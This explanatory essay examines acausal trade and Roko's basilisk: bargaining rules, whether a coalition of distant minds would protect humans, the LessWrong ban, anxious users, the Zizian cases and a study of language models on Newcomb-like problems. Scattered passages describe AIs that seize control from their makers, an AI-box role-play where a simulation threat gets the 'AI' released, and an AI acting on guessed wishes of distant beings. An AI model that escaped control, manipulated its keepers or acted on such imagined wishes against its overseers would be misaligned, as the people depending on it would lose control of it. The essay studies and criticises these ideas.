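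Suppose the United States and China each think they have an even chance of dominating the future. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, this gamble is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would prefer an equal split that guarantees each 5,000. But once one side learned it was going to win, it would have no more reason to share. As with the digit of pi, information that would help one side could destroy an arrangement that both wanted beforehand.

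Forethought is mainly concerned that people will make early deals before they are wise enough to understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

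One safeguard is a clause that voids an agreement if a party seriously misjudged it at the time. Losing a fair bet would not void it. The parties could choose a future AI model to decide whether there had been a mistake, based on what they could have known when they agreed. Open-minded updatelessness is similar in that the driver keeps to her policy after ordinary bad luck but revises it if she had overlooked something she should have considered.

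Forethought also suggests limiting how much anyone can commit, perhaps to 10% of their eventual claim on future resources, so that nobody can lose everything through a bad decision. Agreements could also last for a fixed term. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would turn out to be. But parties who know an agreement is about to expire may race to strengthen their positions before negotiating the next one.

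Human parties can write these safeguards into a contract and choose someone to interpret it. An agent bargaining with distant minds could limit its own commitments in similar ways, but it would have no arbiter. If a counterparty could predict what would persuade the agent to back out, it could plan around the safeguard, as the sane opponent did with the open-minded driver.

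## Whether a coalition of distant agents would protect its weaker members

Critch's case for coalition reasoning is reassuring only if the coalition would treat humans well. A large population can reach an agreement that serves its powerful members and ignores everyone else. Humans control very little beyond the surface of one planet and can't yet reason precisely about any distant mind, so they would probably be among the weakest parties to such an agreement.

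### Norms or a merger

In the comments on *Acausal normalcy*, Wei Dai asked why civilisations wouldn't merge their utility functions instead of settling on norms. He also questioned who the members would be. Dai thinks AI poses a very high risk to humanity and sees no reason to think humanity is unusual, so most of the agents trading acausally might be AIs that other civilisations created by accident and that do not share their makers' values. He thought this made the acausal economy even harder to reason about.

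Critch answered only the question about merging. He doubted that any single reason would decide it, just as no single reason explains why human societies have laws. But he argued that merging is risky for an agent that has not first settled its boundaries.

The outcome depends heavily on the rule for merging. In the earlier example, an agent that exaggerated its preferences a thousandfold would take everything under a rule that maximises the sum of gains, but only half under the Nash solution, which maximises their product. Critch cites Scott Garrabrant's observation that multiplying gains is more like having a boundary between the agents than adding them is.

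A much smaller exaggeration is enough. Suppose agents A and B are dividing 10 units, and B reports that it values each unit twice as much as A does. If A receives x units, the sum of their reported values is x + 2(10 − x) = 20 − x, which is largest when A receives nothing. The product is x × 2(10 − x). B's report doubles the product for every possible division, so it is still largest when each agent receives 5.

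The sum gives B everything because B's tenth unit is worth as much to it as its first. If each agent's utility grew with the square root of what it received, the sum would be √x + 2√(10 − x), and A would get 2 units. The agents could also cancel B's exaggeration by agreeing that receiving all 10 units counts as 1 for each of them. In the original example, however, the sum would then be 1 for every division, so maximizing it would not favor any of them.

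Multiplying the two sides' gains protects A from exaggeration but not from force, because the Nash solution measures those gains against what each side would have without an agreement. Suppose B could seize 8 units in a fight that destroyed the other 2. An agreement would save those 2 units, and the rule would split them equally, leaving A with 1 and B with 9. If B could seize all 10 intact, A would get nothing.

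| Rule and circumstances | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, B reports double | 0 | 10 |
| Sum, B reports double, extra units matter less | 2 | 8 |
| Product, neither can use force | 5 | 5 |
| Product, B can seize 8 | 1 | 9 |

The last two rows support Critch's view that boundaries come before merging. If both agents already accept a norm against seizing things, B can't count what it would take by force, and A gets 5 units instead of 1. But the norm leaves B 4 units worse off, so B has a reason to resist it unless B needs the same protection from someone else.

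Dai's second question affects which norms to expect. Critch returned to the subject in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), where he asks whether beings from very different civilisations would call an act "good" or "bad" if they all knew they were trying to give the same answer. He thinks they would call stealing bad, because any group that makes plans, whatever the plans are, needs to know what resources it will have. An AI that wants only paperclips still needs its factories to be safe from other AIs, so a population of escaped AIs could agree on property and trade.

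It is harder to see why they would agree to protect the weak. An AI that took control from its makers did so by overriding agents weaker than itself. If most members gained their power that way, most of the coalition would have violated a norm against it. They might still adopt one for the future, but their history gives little reason to expect it. One commenter on *Acausal normalcy* expected the most aggressive expanders to control most of the resources, because they would outcompete everyone else.

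### Breaking away from an agreement

Critch pointed out that anyone proposing a combined utility function would have to check whether some group of civilisations could overthrow it by merging in opposition. For some bargaining problems, no agreement passes this check.

Suppose A, B and C are dividing 12 units, and any two of them can take the whole prize. An equal split gives each 4, but A and B can do better by leaving C out and taking 6 each. C can then offer B 7 and keep 5, after which A can win C over by offering 6. No division is stable, because someone must receive more than nothing, which leaves the other two with less than 12 between them. Those two would gain by taking the whole prize and sharing the difference. Game theorists say that such a game has an empty core.

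Agents with no contact can't seize anything from each other, but they can still leave another agent out of a trade. Agents A and B could each spend resources on what the other values and ignore what agent C values.

The players have some reason not to start breaking away. If every pair is equally likely to form, each player has a two-thirds chance of getting 6, for an average of 4. An equal split gives each of them 4 without the risk. If their choices are correlated, A's decision to stay is also evidence that B and C will stay.

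But this reasoning depends on each player being as likely as the others to be left out. Suppose instead that A and B can take the prize together, while C can't help either of them take anything. Then C can't tempt either of them away, so A and B can share all 12 units. Humans may be closer to C's position in this second game.

*Schelling Goodness* asks whether it is good or bad to irrevocably exclude a class of intelligent systems, such as humans or AIs, from the pool of potential partners. Critch thinks the shared answer is "bad". He also thinks the shared answer would approve of provisional caution in choosing partners, since that rewards agents whose trustworthiness others can see. A coalition could therefore keep humans waiting for a very long time without breaking the norm against irrevocable exclusion.

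His definition of stealing may also leave weak beings unprotected. It covers taking resources from an agent "capable of mutual coordination", but excludes predation and parasitism where these are stable and expected. If a powerful civilisation had always taken what it wanted from beings too simple to bargain with, this might not count as stealing.

A reader made a related objection in a comment on *Schelling Goodness*. A civilisation that robs outsiders might accept that "stealing is bad" is the shared answer but find the question unnatural, because it combines two different acts. If someone asked about each separately, the shared answers might be that stealing from one's own group is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Critch had already argued that such a civilisation recognises the norm within its own group and can see that larger groups would need it too. This answers the objection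 well when outsiders may later become partners, but less well when nobody expects ever to need them.

Critch also separates recognising a norm from following it. In one of his examples, about 1% of the population follows a norm and nearly everyone else has no norm on the matter, yet that norm could still be the shared answer if the argument for it is easy to see. Weaker members would benefit only to the extent that stronger ones followed the norm.

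### What humans could offer

Humans may have more to offer than their present strength suggests. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls whoever has the dominant influence at the largest scale the "cosmic host". The host might consist of advanced civilisations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists and may care about regions it can't reach.

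If our region is one of those, the host can influence it only through agents here who take the host's wishes into account. Humans are poor at carrying out those wishes, because they don't know what the host wants and can change very little. A superintelligence would understand the wishes better and could change more, and humans may decide what kind of superintelligence this region gets. Bostrom suggests that a cooperative one could be a valuable trading partner for the host's members.

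This gives the host a reason to care about what humans build, but not necessarily about what happens to humans afterwards. Once the superintelligence exists, humans may have nothing left to trade. They would then depend on its loyalty, the host's goodwill, or a norm against discarding partners who are no longer useful.

### The objection from fluency

The April 2026 post defending the basilisk accepts that distant minds probably have norms against harming others, but doubts that these norms cover humans. It suggests that the minds that count may be those that can reason acausally with fluency, and that humans aren't fluent by any reasonable definition. The post compares this to how people treat animals. People accept that animals can suffer, but they kill and eat them in large numbers and leave them out of any bargaining, partly because animals can't explain the inconsistency.

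The author considers the reply that a norm against causing harm is simpler than one with an exception for less fluent beings, and so more likely to be universal, but answers that simplicity can't be the only thing that matters, or every intelligent mind would be preoccupied with the simplest parts of logic.

A stronger reply draws on the same post, which argues that humans can be victims of acausal extortion because they need to understand only one short argument, not a whole superintelligence. The post says that taking part in acausal norms is equally undemanding, for the same reason. If so, humans are fluent enough for the norms to apply to them. If the requirements are much higher, humans probably can't detect a distant threatener's policy either, and the threatener would gain nothing by threatening them. To avoid both conclusions, the post would have to show that extortion requires less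 fluency than taking part in the norms does.

Failing to qualify could still harm humans in other ways, since an agent that gains nothing by threatening them might use their planet for something else. But a norm can protect beings who had no part in making it. Infants can't negotiate, and most societies protect them because adults care about them. The law sometimes protects animals for the same reason, though much less. This protection depends on what the powerful members value, which Dai's second question leaves uncertain.

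### The fear of meeting someone stronger

A more hopeful argument is that even a strong agent may be weaker than others. It might therefore support a norm that protects the weak, in the hope that stronger agents will spare it too.

Suppose a civilisation gains 3 by exploiting a weaker one and 2 by treating it fairly. The weaker one gets 0 if exploited and 2 if treated fairly. Let q be the chance that the first civilisation later meets a stronger one, which treats others as they have treated weaker civilisations. Treating the weaker one fairly is then worth 2 + 2q on average to the first civilisation, and exploiting it is worth 3, so fairness is better whenever q is above one half.

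Even on these figures, the argument works only if enough of the stronger civilisations follow the rule. If only half of them do and the rest exploit everyone, fairness is worth 2 + q. A civilisation certain to meet a stronger one would then do equally well either way, and any other would do better to exploit. If nobody follows the rule, exploiting a weaker civilisation always gains 1 more than treating it fairly. General exploitation is therefore just as stable as general fairness, and the argument doesn't explain why a population would end up with one rather than the other.

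One forum user has simulated repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which players differ in power, can die and gain reputations for aggression. Cooperative strategies usually outlasted aggressive ones. Very occasionally, depending on the settings, the only survivor was an "Opportunist" that exploited weaker players but cooperated with stronger ones as long as they cooperated with it. The simulation is informal, and its players can observe each other, unlike agents with no contact. Still, the presence of stronger players did not stop the Opportunist from exploiting weaker ones.

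A later review of *Acausal normalcy* found much of the post useful but raised three similar doubts. Some agents have less to fear from others, so they have less reason to be kind. It isn't clear whose treatment counts, and humans may not be advanced enough to qualify. Finally, humans may already have marked themselves as defectors by how they treat animals, in which case the rule that was supposed to protect them would let others exploit them.

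Humans could try to improve their record, and one might hope that, under a sensible norm, a civilisation would be judged by what it does once it understands the norm. But uncertainty about who counts as weak doesn't always help the weak. A strong agent unsure of its rank would want the protected group to extend down far enough to include itself. It gains nothing from extending the group further unless it fears that a much stronger agent would regard it as no better than an animal. The April 2026 post mentions this possibility but notes that a superintelligence might have good reason to think itself above every threshold that matters.

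### Newcomers who open the door themselves

Even generous norms might not help a civilisation that hasn't learned to use them. The commenter who expected Critch's norms to matter little while humanity was building AI thought that distant agents might have reached stable norms among themselves, but that humanity was entering their territory unprepared. Such norms maintain an existing order, whereas the years before superintelligence are a period of rapid change.

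The commenter was particularly doubtful about consent, the principle Critch relies on most. People are building powerful AI systems without understanding what goes on inside them, which the commenter compared to signing a contract with a demon without reading it. If building such a system counts as consenting to whatever emerges from it, norms about consent offer no protection.

Consent arguably requires understanding. Human law sometimes refuses to enforce agreements that one party could not have understood, and distant civilisations might do the same. But agents with no contact can't step in to apply that standard on Earth. Critch did not dispute the commenter's conclusion.

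### Deferring to norms one has guessed

Bostrom draws a more demanding conclusion than Critch. If cosmic norms exist, he thinks humans have prudential and moral reasons to respect them, and to make sure that any superintelligence they build does too. The prudential reason is that the host may treat us according to how we behave. One possible moral reason is that morality partly consists of such norms. Even if it doesn't, we may owe others some deference, as a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment should leave the window open if everyone else has asked her to, even if she is strong enough to close it. The host's members may also know more about morality than we do, since they know more about nearly everything else.

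Bostrom applies the same humility to how much weight each member's wishes should receive. He lists several possible schemes, including one vote per person, one per civilisation, one per joule of free energy, and more votes for the powerful. He thinks we should not insist on whichever seems fairest to us. The choice of scheme would matter greatly to a weak member. If a coalition consisted of one human civilisation and one superintelligence with a million times as much energy, humans would have half the votes if each civilisation had one, but about a millionth if votes were allocated by energy. Bostrom's advice implies that humans should accept the second scheme if it was the established order.

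A person who defers to the host has to guess what it wants. Bostrom acknowledges that, without direct communication, our own moral thinking may be our only access to the host's opinions. The review of *Acausal normalcy* gives an example of what such thinking could miss. Most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals, for reasons we know nothing about, and have a norm against them. We probably couldn't discover that norm by reflecting on Earth, however long we tried. Critch recognises the danger of projecting human intuitions onto imagined aliens. He tries to reduce it by asking what norms any civilisation would need to function, and by looking for cases where the answer conflicts with our own intuitions.

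Bostrom considers a host made up mostly of misaligned AIs, which turned out differently from what their makers intended. If such failures usually produce the same goal, the host might prefer our AI to fail in the same way. If they produce several competing goals, all demanding as many resources as possible, the host might prefer us to succeed, because human values are easier to satisfy. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. Someone trying to obey the host would need to know which case was real before deciding whether to make AI safe, and could only guess.

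Bostrom also tentatively concludes that the host would dislike delays that greatly raise the chance that humans never build superintelligence. He worries less about a leading developer pausing for six months to check its safety measures than about a global moratorium, which might gain support and become permanent. He adds that the host may want humans to solve the alignment problem first, if that does not greatly increase the risk of never building superintelligence. But anyone who acted on this conclusion would be taking a side in a major human decision because of the supposed wishes of beings who may not exist. Like the basilisk, Bostrom's host would want people to create a powerful AI. It makes no threats, but the evidence for its wishes is no more direct than the evidence for the basilisk's.

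Critch thinks acausal considerations should change people's priorities much less. He expects them to add some support for widely shared values such as honesty and nonviolence, and he does not think they make AI safety less important.

Deference to an imagined coalition can therefore be a form of lock-in if people precommit to it permanently, for instance by building it into a superintelligence. Merely believing that the coalition exists doesn't bind anyone, because a person can change her mind. Bostrom describes an extreme case, in which an AI fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it came to think the host would prefer it not to exist. He expects the AI to judge this better than humans could, but if it was wrong, no distant civilisation could correct it, and everyone who depended on it would suffer.

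A simple example shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that a coalition exists and wants it to take some irreversible step. Acting gains the agent 10 if this belief is right and loses it 10 if the belief is wrong, so acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the agent waits, it has a 50% chance of learning the truth. If it learns the truth, it acts only if the belief was right, which is worth 6 on average. If it learns nothing, it can still act, which is worth 2 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 4 on average, minus any loss from the delay, and is better than acting at once if that loss is less than 2.

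Bostrom sees value in keeping resources available until humans hear from the host or come closer to its level of understanding. But he warns that cosmic norms might require something of us now, and that a better-informed humanity might be less willing to follow them. People who don't know how powerful they will become have a selfish reason to support fair rules, and they may lose that reason once they find out. Forethought's early agreements depend on uncertainty in the same way. This is a reason to support fair institutions early, but not to obey detailed instructions that nobody has received.

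Critch advises readers to take time and space to decide whether they want such norms to influence their judgment at all. His belief that distant civilisations would tolerate this is a guess about the coalition. Bostrom is less reassuring. He suggests that the host might judge people's attitudes and methods of reasoning as well as their final choices, and remarks that "Game theory may be morally suspect." A frightened reader could take that as a reason to doubt every thought she has about the subject.

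Critch's advice is still sensible if his guess is wrong, because a person who hurries has no better idea of what the coalition wants. People can also accept most of the norms he proposes, such as staying out of other people's homes unless invited, for ordinary reasons. Following those norms doesn't bind anyone to an imagined coalition. The risk of lock-in arises when someone's only reason for doing something she would otherwise reject is that distant beings would supposedly approve.

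## What has happened to people and AI models that reason this way

Nobody has observed a distant mind carrying out a threat against someone who imagined it, but the idea has frightened people since at least 2010. When Roko posted his argument on LessWrong that July, he mentioned that one person at the Singularity Institute, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked, had terrible nightmares from worrying about it. The person wished to remain anonymous.

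### The 2010 post and the ban

Yudkowsky replied to Roko in capital letters and called him an idiot. He then deleted the post and its comments, and banned the subject from the site. In his reply, he said he wanted to spare people nightmares and avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail anyone who thought about them in enough detail. He added that he doubted anyone foolish enough to try would know the necessary detail, and wasn't sure he knew it himself.

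Many outsiders concluded that Yudkowsky believed the argument. He denied this in later comments, which the Alignment Forum quotes. He had thought it obvious that an AI serving humanity's values would never torture people for having heard of it, but he feared that some unknown variant of the argument might work. He thought nobody could benefit from reading the post, so he saw no reason to leave it up, however unlikely the danger was. He was also shocked that Roko, who thought the danger might be real, had put it on the public internet. He called his outburst foolish.

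He gave this explanation after years of criticism, but it largely fits what he wrote in 2010. His original reply treated blackmail by distant minds as a danger that called for great caution, but it did not endorse Roko's claim about a benevolent AI.

The ban made the argument famous. A few months later, an anonymous editor of RationalWiki, a website critical of LessWrong, wrote that LessWrong users believed in an idea too horrible to discuss. The users could not easily correct the claim on LessWrong because they were not allowed to discuss the subject there. RationalWiki remained the main source on the episode for several years, and in 2014 Slate published an article describing LessWrong users as "freaked out".

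Some retellings also reversed Roko's conclusion by presenting the basilisk as a reason to give money to AI research, although Roko had argued that nobody should build an AI of this kind. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post, reports that a commenter in the original discussion told Roko that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, and Roko answered that he was on the side of the mob. According to the post, the sites that described the basilisk as a fundraising argument never gave an example of anyone using it that way.

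Both LessWrong's account and the Alignment Forum entry report that most users rejected the basilisk argument at the time. Commenters objected that an AI would have no reason to follow through once it existed. Gwern, a long-standing user, wrote that only a few people seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. Both accounts come from within the community, and neither includes a survey. But the outsiders who claimed that LessWrong believed in the basilisk had weaker evidence, because they relied on Yudkowsky's moderation rather than on what users thought.

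More recently, the April 2026 post arguing that the basilisk may work on humans had a net score of −8 on LessWrong, which also suggests that the community doesn't accept the argument. Readers may have been voting on the quality of the writing as well as its conclusion.

The ban had ended by December 2016. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* invited people to discuss the subject again, although moderators could still remove poor discussions.

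One commenter pointed out that nobody hears about successful censorship, so the episode is little evidence of how often censorship fails, though people often cite it as proof that suppressing an idea spreads it. Another described forums where moderators silently remove individual comments and hardly anyone notices. The episode does at least show a difficulty with Yudkowsky's advice not to think about distant blackmailers in detail. A person can follow that advice privately, but announcing it to a large audience makes people curious about what they are supposed to avoid.

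### People who cannot stop worrying

According to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a new user distressed about the basilisk or a similar threat turns up on LessWrong about once a month. Other users used to explain why the threat didn't work, and the newcomer would respond with a special case the explanation hadn't covered. Raemon, the moderator who wrote the post, found that no amount of explanation really satisfied these newcomers, who still wondered whether they had misunderstood something and were vulnerable.

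An earlier LessWrong discussion followed this pattern. A new user accepted that humans can't model a superintelligence well enough for it to extort them, but then imagined an alien who controlled one. The alien would watch a simulation of the user and threaten to torture copies of them. The user thought the usual reassurance about superintelligences no longer applied, because an alien's mind would be easier to model.

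A commenter replied that countless aliens would be making incompatible demands. The user took this to mean that some alien would punish them whatever they did. When the commenter objected that the user didn't know what the alien wanted, the user answered that this didn't matter, because understanding how such threats worked was dangerous in itself.

By then the fear no longer depended on anything an extortionist could gain. An extortionist benefits only if its victim does something it wants, so it gains nothing by threatening a victim who can't tell what that is. The commenter made this point several times without effect and eventually gave up.

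A moderator had warned at the start of the discussion that this might happen, and said they often declined to publish first posts of this kind. The moderator compared the worried user to a depressed person who says life is terrible for a particular reason. A friend may refute the reason, but the person remains depressed because it was never the real cause. The user replied that knowing about the anxiety loop did not help them escape it, and that they tended to accept new ideas quickly. They said that if someone had shown them proof that God existed, they would have abandoned seven years of atheism and become a priest. The moderator thought most people are protected by a habit of not acting too readily on ideas, even ones they believe.

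Raemon therefore advises people to step away from the subject instead of studying it further to relieve their anxiety. He suggests finding another interest, going outside, sleeping enough, exercising and spending time with friends. Someone who needs to talk about the fear could ask a friend to take it seriously for one or two conversations, with the aim of understanding it well enough to move on. He also recommends therapy, and suggests seeing a psychiatrist if the thoughts are persistent and intrusive. He guesses offhand that depression or anxiety needing medical attention contributes to more than 30% of cases that last longer than a month.

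He admits that he has not seen anyone go from being very worried to not being worried, so he can't say which of his suggestions work. Some people may recover without his knowing, since those who stop worrying have little reason to return and tell a moderator, while those who remain frightened keep posting.

The monthly figure amounts to about a dozen people a year, but it leaves out anyone who worries without writing to the site. Nobody can turn it into a rate without knowing how many people encounter the idea. Raemon also knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and are calm about it. His acquaintances aren't a random sample, but they show that a person can accept much of the theory without becoming frightened.

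The reports Critch heard of harm to people's mental health are weaker evidence because they reached him second-hand. He attributes the harm to the subject being presented too often through its worst cases, which is plausible because the frightened users imagine torturers far more often than trading partners. But people who are already anxious may seek out the worst cases however the subject is presented. Critch did not compare people who were introduced to the idea in different ways, so we can't tell from his remark which explanation is right.

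Drawing on Critch's view, Raemon suggests that people who can't stop thinking about acausal trade consider how a healthy society of distant civilisations would work, though he is only somewhat optimistic about this. It could make their thoughts less frightening, but it also keeps them thinking about a subject he advises them to leave alone.

All these observations come from people running or using a forum, and none was a clinical assessment. They can't establish whether the basilisk causes anxiety in people who would otherwise be well or becomes a focus for existing anxiety. Raemon suspects the second in many cases. The person with nightmares in 2010 might have been an example. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* had the impression that the person most upset by the basilisk was prone to anxiety and obsession.

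The accounts do show lock-in by fixation. The user who imagined the alien could not stop thinking about it, although they hadn't settled on a demand to obey or a decision theory that required obedience. Their fear is not evidence that an alien had any power over them, because reading about extortion by distant minds would be just as likely to frighten people if such extortion were impossible.

There is also one report of such an argument persuading someone. Another commenter on the same post recalled an experiment in which one person played an AI confined to a box and another played its keeper. According to the commenter, who gave no details, the keeper let the AI out after it used an argument like Armstrong's threat to simulate him. If this happened, it shows that the argument can persuade someone during a role-play. But the "AI" was a person talking directly to the keeper, so it had a causal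 influence that a distant mind lacks.

### The Zizians and the refusal to yield

Another risk is that someone takes an argument for resisting blackmail as a reason never to give way in ordinary disputes. Accounts of a small offshoot of the rationalist community have raised this possibility. Outsiders call its members Zizians, after Ziz LaSota, whom they often describe as the leader. The members do not use the name and deny having a clear leader.

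*'Zizian' cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity* (Scolforo and Whittle, 2026) links the Zizians to six deaths. Members' beliefs also include anarchism and unusual theories about the two halves of the brain. They reportedly drew on Yudkowsky's earlier theory, timeless decision theory, and understood it to require that they resolutely oppose blackmail and other things they considered wrong.

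The theory's case for refusing blackmail holds only if the blackmailer foresees the refusal. If the blackmailer in Yudkowsky and Soares's example wrongly expected payment half the time, refusing would cost the agent $500,000 on average, so it should pay the $1,000. People in ordinary disputes seldom predict each other accurately enough for the argument to work, and many of their demands are not blackmail.

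Yudkowsky's own account of resisting unfair demands doesn't call for unlimited escalation either. In an example the Alignment Forum quotes, he and another person have $10 to divide, and the other person threatens to leave both with nothing unless he gets $6. Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, so he would agree with a probability slightly below five in six. The other person then receives slightly less than $5 on average and gains nothing by demanding more. Refusing costs Yudkowsky the $4 he would have received, but he doesn't escalate further over the extra dollar.

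He is much harsher towards agents that threaten to do whatever their victims most hate. He imagines a society that teaches children to destroy such agents, but not to threaten them in the same way. That rule would be dangerous if followed by anyone quick to see ordinary opponents as extortionists.

The deaths did not all arise from one dispute, and the cases against the people accused are separate.

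| Deaths | Legal position |
|---|---|
| An associate of the group, November 2022, shot by her landlord, who said he was defending himself from an attack | Two alleged attackers face murder charges, with a trial due in January 2027 |
| A member's parents, December 2022 | Their daughter faces murder charges |
| The landlord, January 2025 | An associate of the group faces a murder charge |
| A US Border Patrol agent and a member of the group, January 2025 | The member's companion pleaded not guilty to charges connected with the agent's death, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty |

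These are charges, and the reports mention no convictions for any of the deaths. Early in 2026, WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported that seven members were in jail in three states awaiting trial. One was released on bail that February. In June, prosecutors charged the daughter, according to the Associated Press's *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026).

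LaSota faces a federal gun charge in Maryland and will represent herself, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026). Two articles by the commentator Andy Ngo, both openly hostile to the group, give further details. *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* reports that LaSota has pleaded not guilty and does not face charges over any of the killings. *Judge denies trans death cult leader's release* reports that on 24 November 2026 a federal judge refused to release her before trial because he considered her a danger and likely to flee.

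The landlord's case comes closest to a dispute about yielding. Members of the group had allegedly stopped paying him rent during the pandemic, and he sued them for the unpaid rent before the 2022 attack. Prosecutors allege that he was killed in 2025 to stop him from testifying about that attack, which is an ordinary motive for murder and can be explained without decision theory.

Even convictions of everyone accused would not establish that a theory about blackmail caused the violence. The group held many other intense beliefs, its members lived in unusual circumstances, and other people have studied the same theory without hurting anyone. The case is a reason to be careful about treating refusal as an absolute duty. It provides no evidence about distant minds, because the people in these disputes could meet, sue and injure one another.

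### How AI models answer Newcomb-like problems

AI models are easier to study, because a researcher can give many models the same problem and compare their answers. In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), Oesterheld and colleagues did this with language models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Some of their questions tested ability and had answers that decision theorists would agree on. For example, causal and evidential decision theorists can agree about what each theory recommends in Newcomb's problem. Other questions tested attitudes, such as which choice a model favours when the theories disagree. The researchers also checked whether simple changes to the prompt affected the answers.

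Attitudes differed considerably between models, but each model's attitude tended to be consistent across different types of question. Models that did better on the ability questions were also more favourable to evidential decision theory. This suggests that the models were not just choosing at random on each puzzle.

A model that prefers evidential reasoning would cooperate with its twin, but if it applied that reasoning consistently, it would also pay the predictor who sends the letter about termites. The most capable models in the study therefore did not favour the theory that best resists this kind of extortion. But a model that favours evidential reasoning in a questionnaire might still refuse to pay when it has real money to lose.

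The link between ability and attitude might exist because better reasoning makes evidential decision theory more appealing, or because the more capable models learned from more text that favours it. The result may also not hold for models released after 2024, when these were available, because later models have had different training.

Two instances of the same model resemble the psychological twins because they share the same training and often give the same answer. But frequent agreement does not show that one instance's choice is evidence about the other's. Suppose each instance independently cooperates 90% of the time. They make the same choice in 82% of games (both cooperate in 81% and both defect in 1%). Yet someone who already knows the 90% figure learns nothing about the second instance's choice by seeing the first's, because the second has a 90% chance of cooperating either way.

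Evidential reasoning would then favour defection, even though the two agree far more often than the 50.05% that was enough for the twins. That threshold assumed the same chance of a match whether the agent cooperated or defected. Here an instance that cooperates has a 90% chance of matching the other, while one that defects has a 10% chance. Copies of a model may therefore cooperate out of shared habit, and an observer could easily mistake this for acausal trade.
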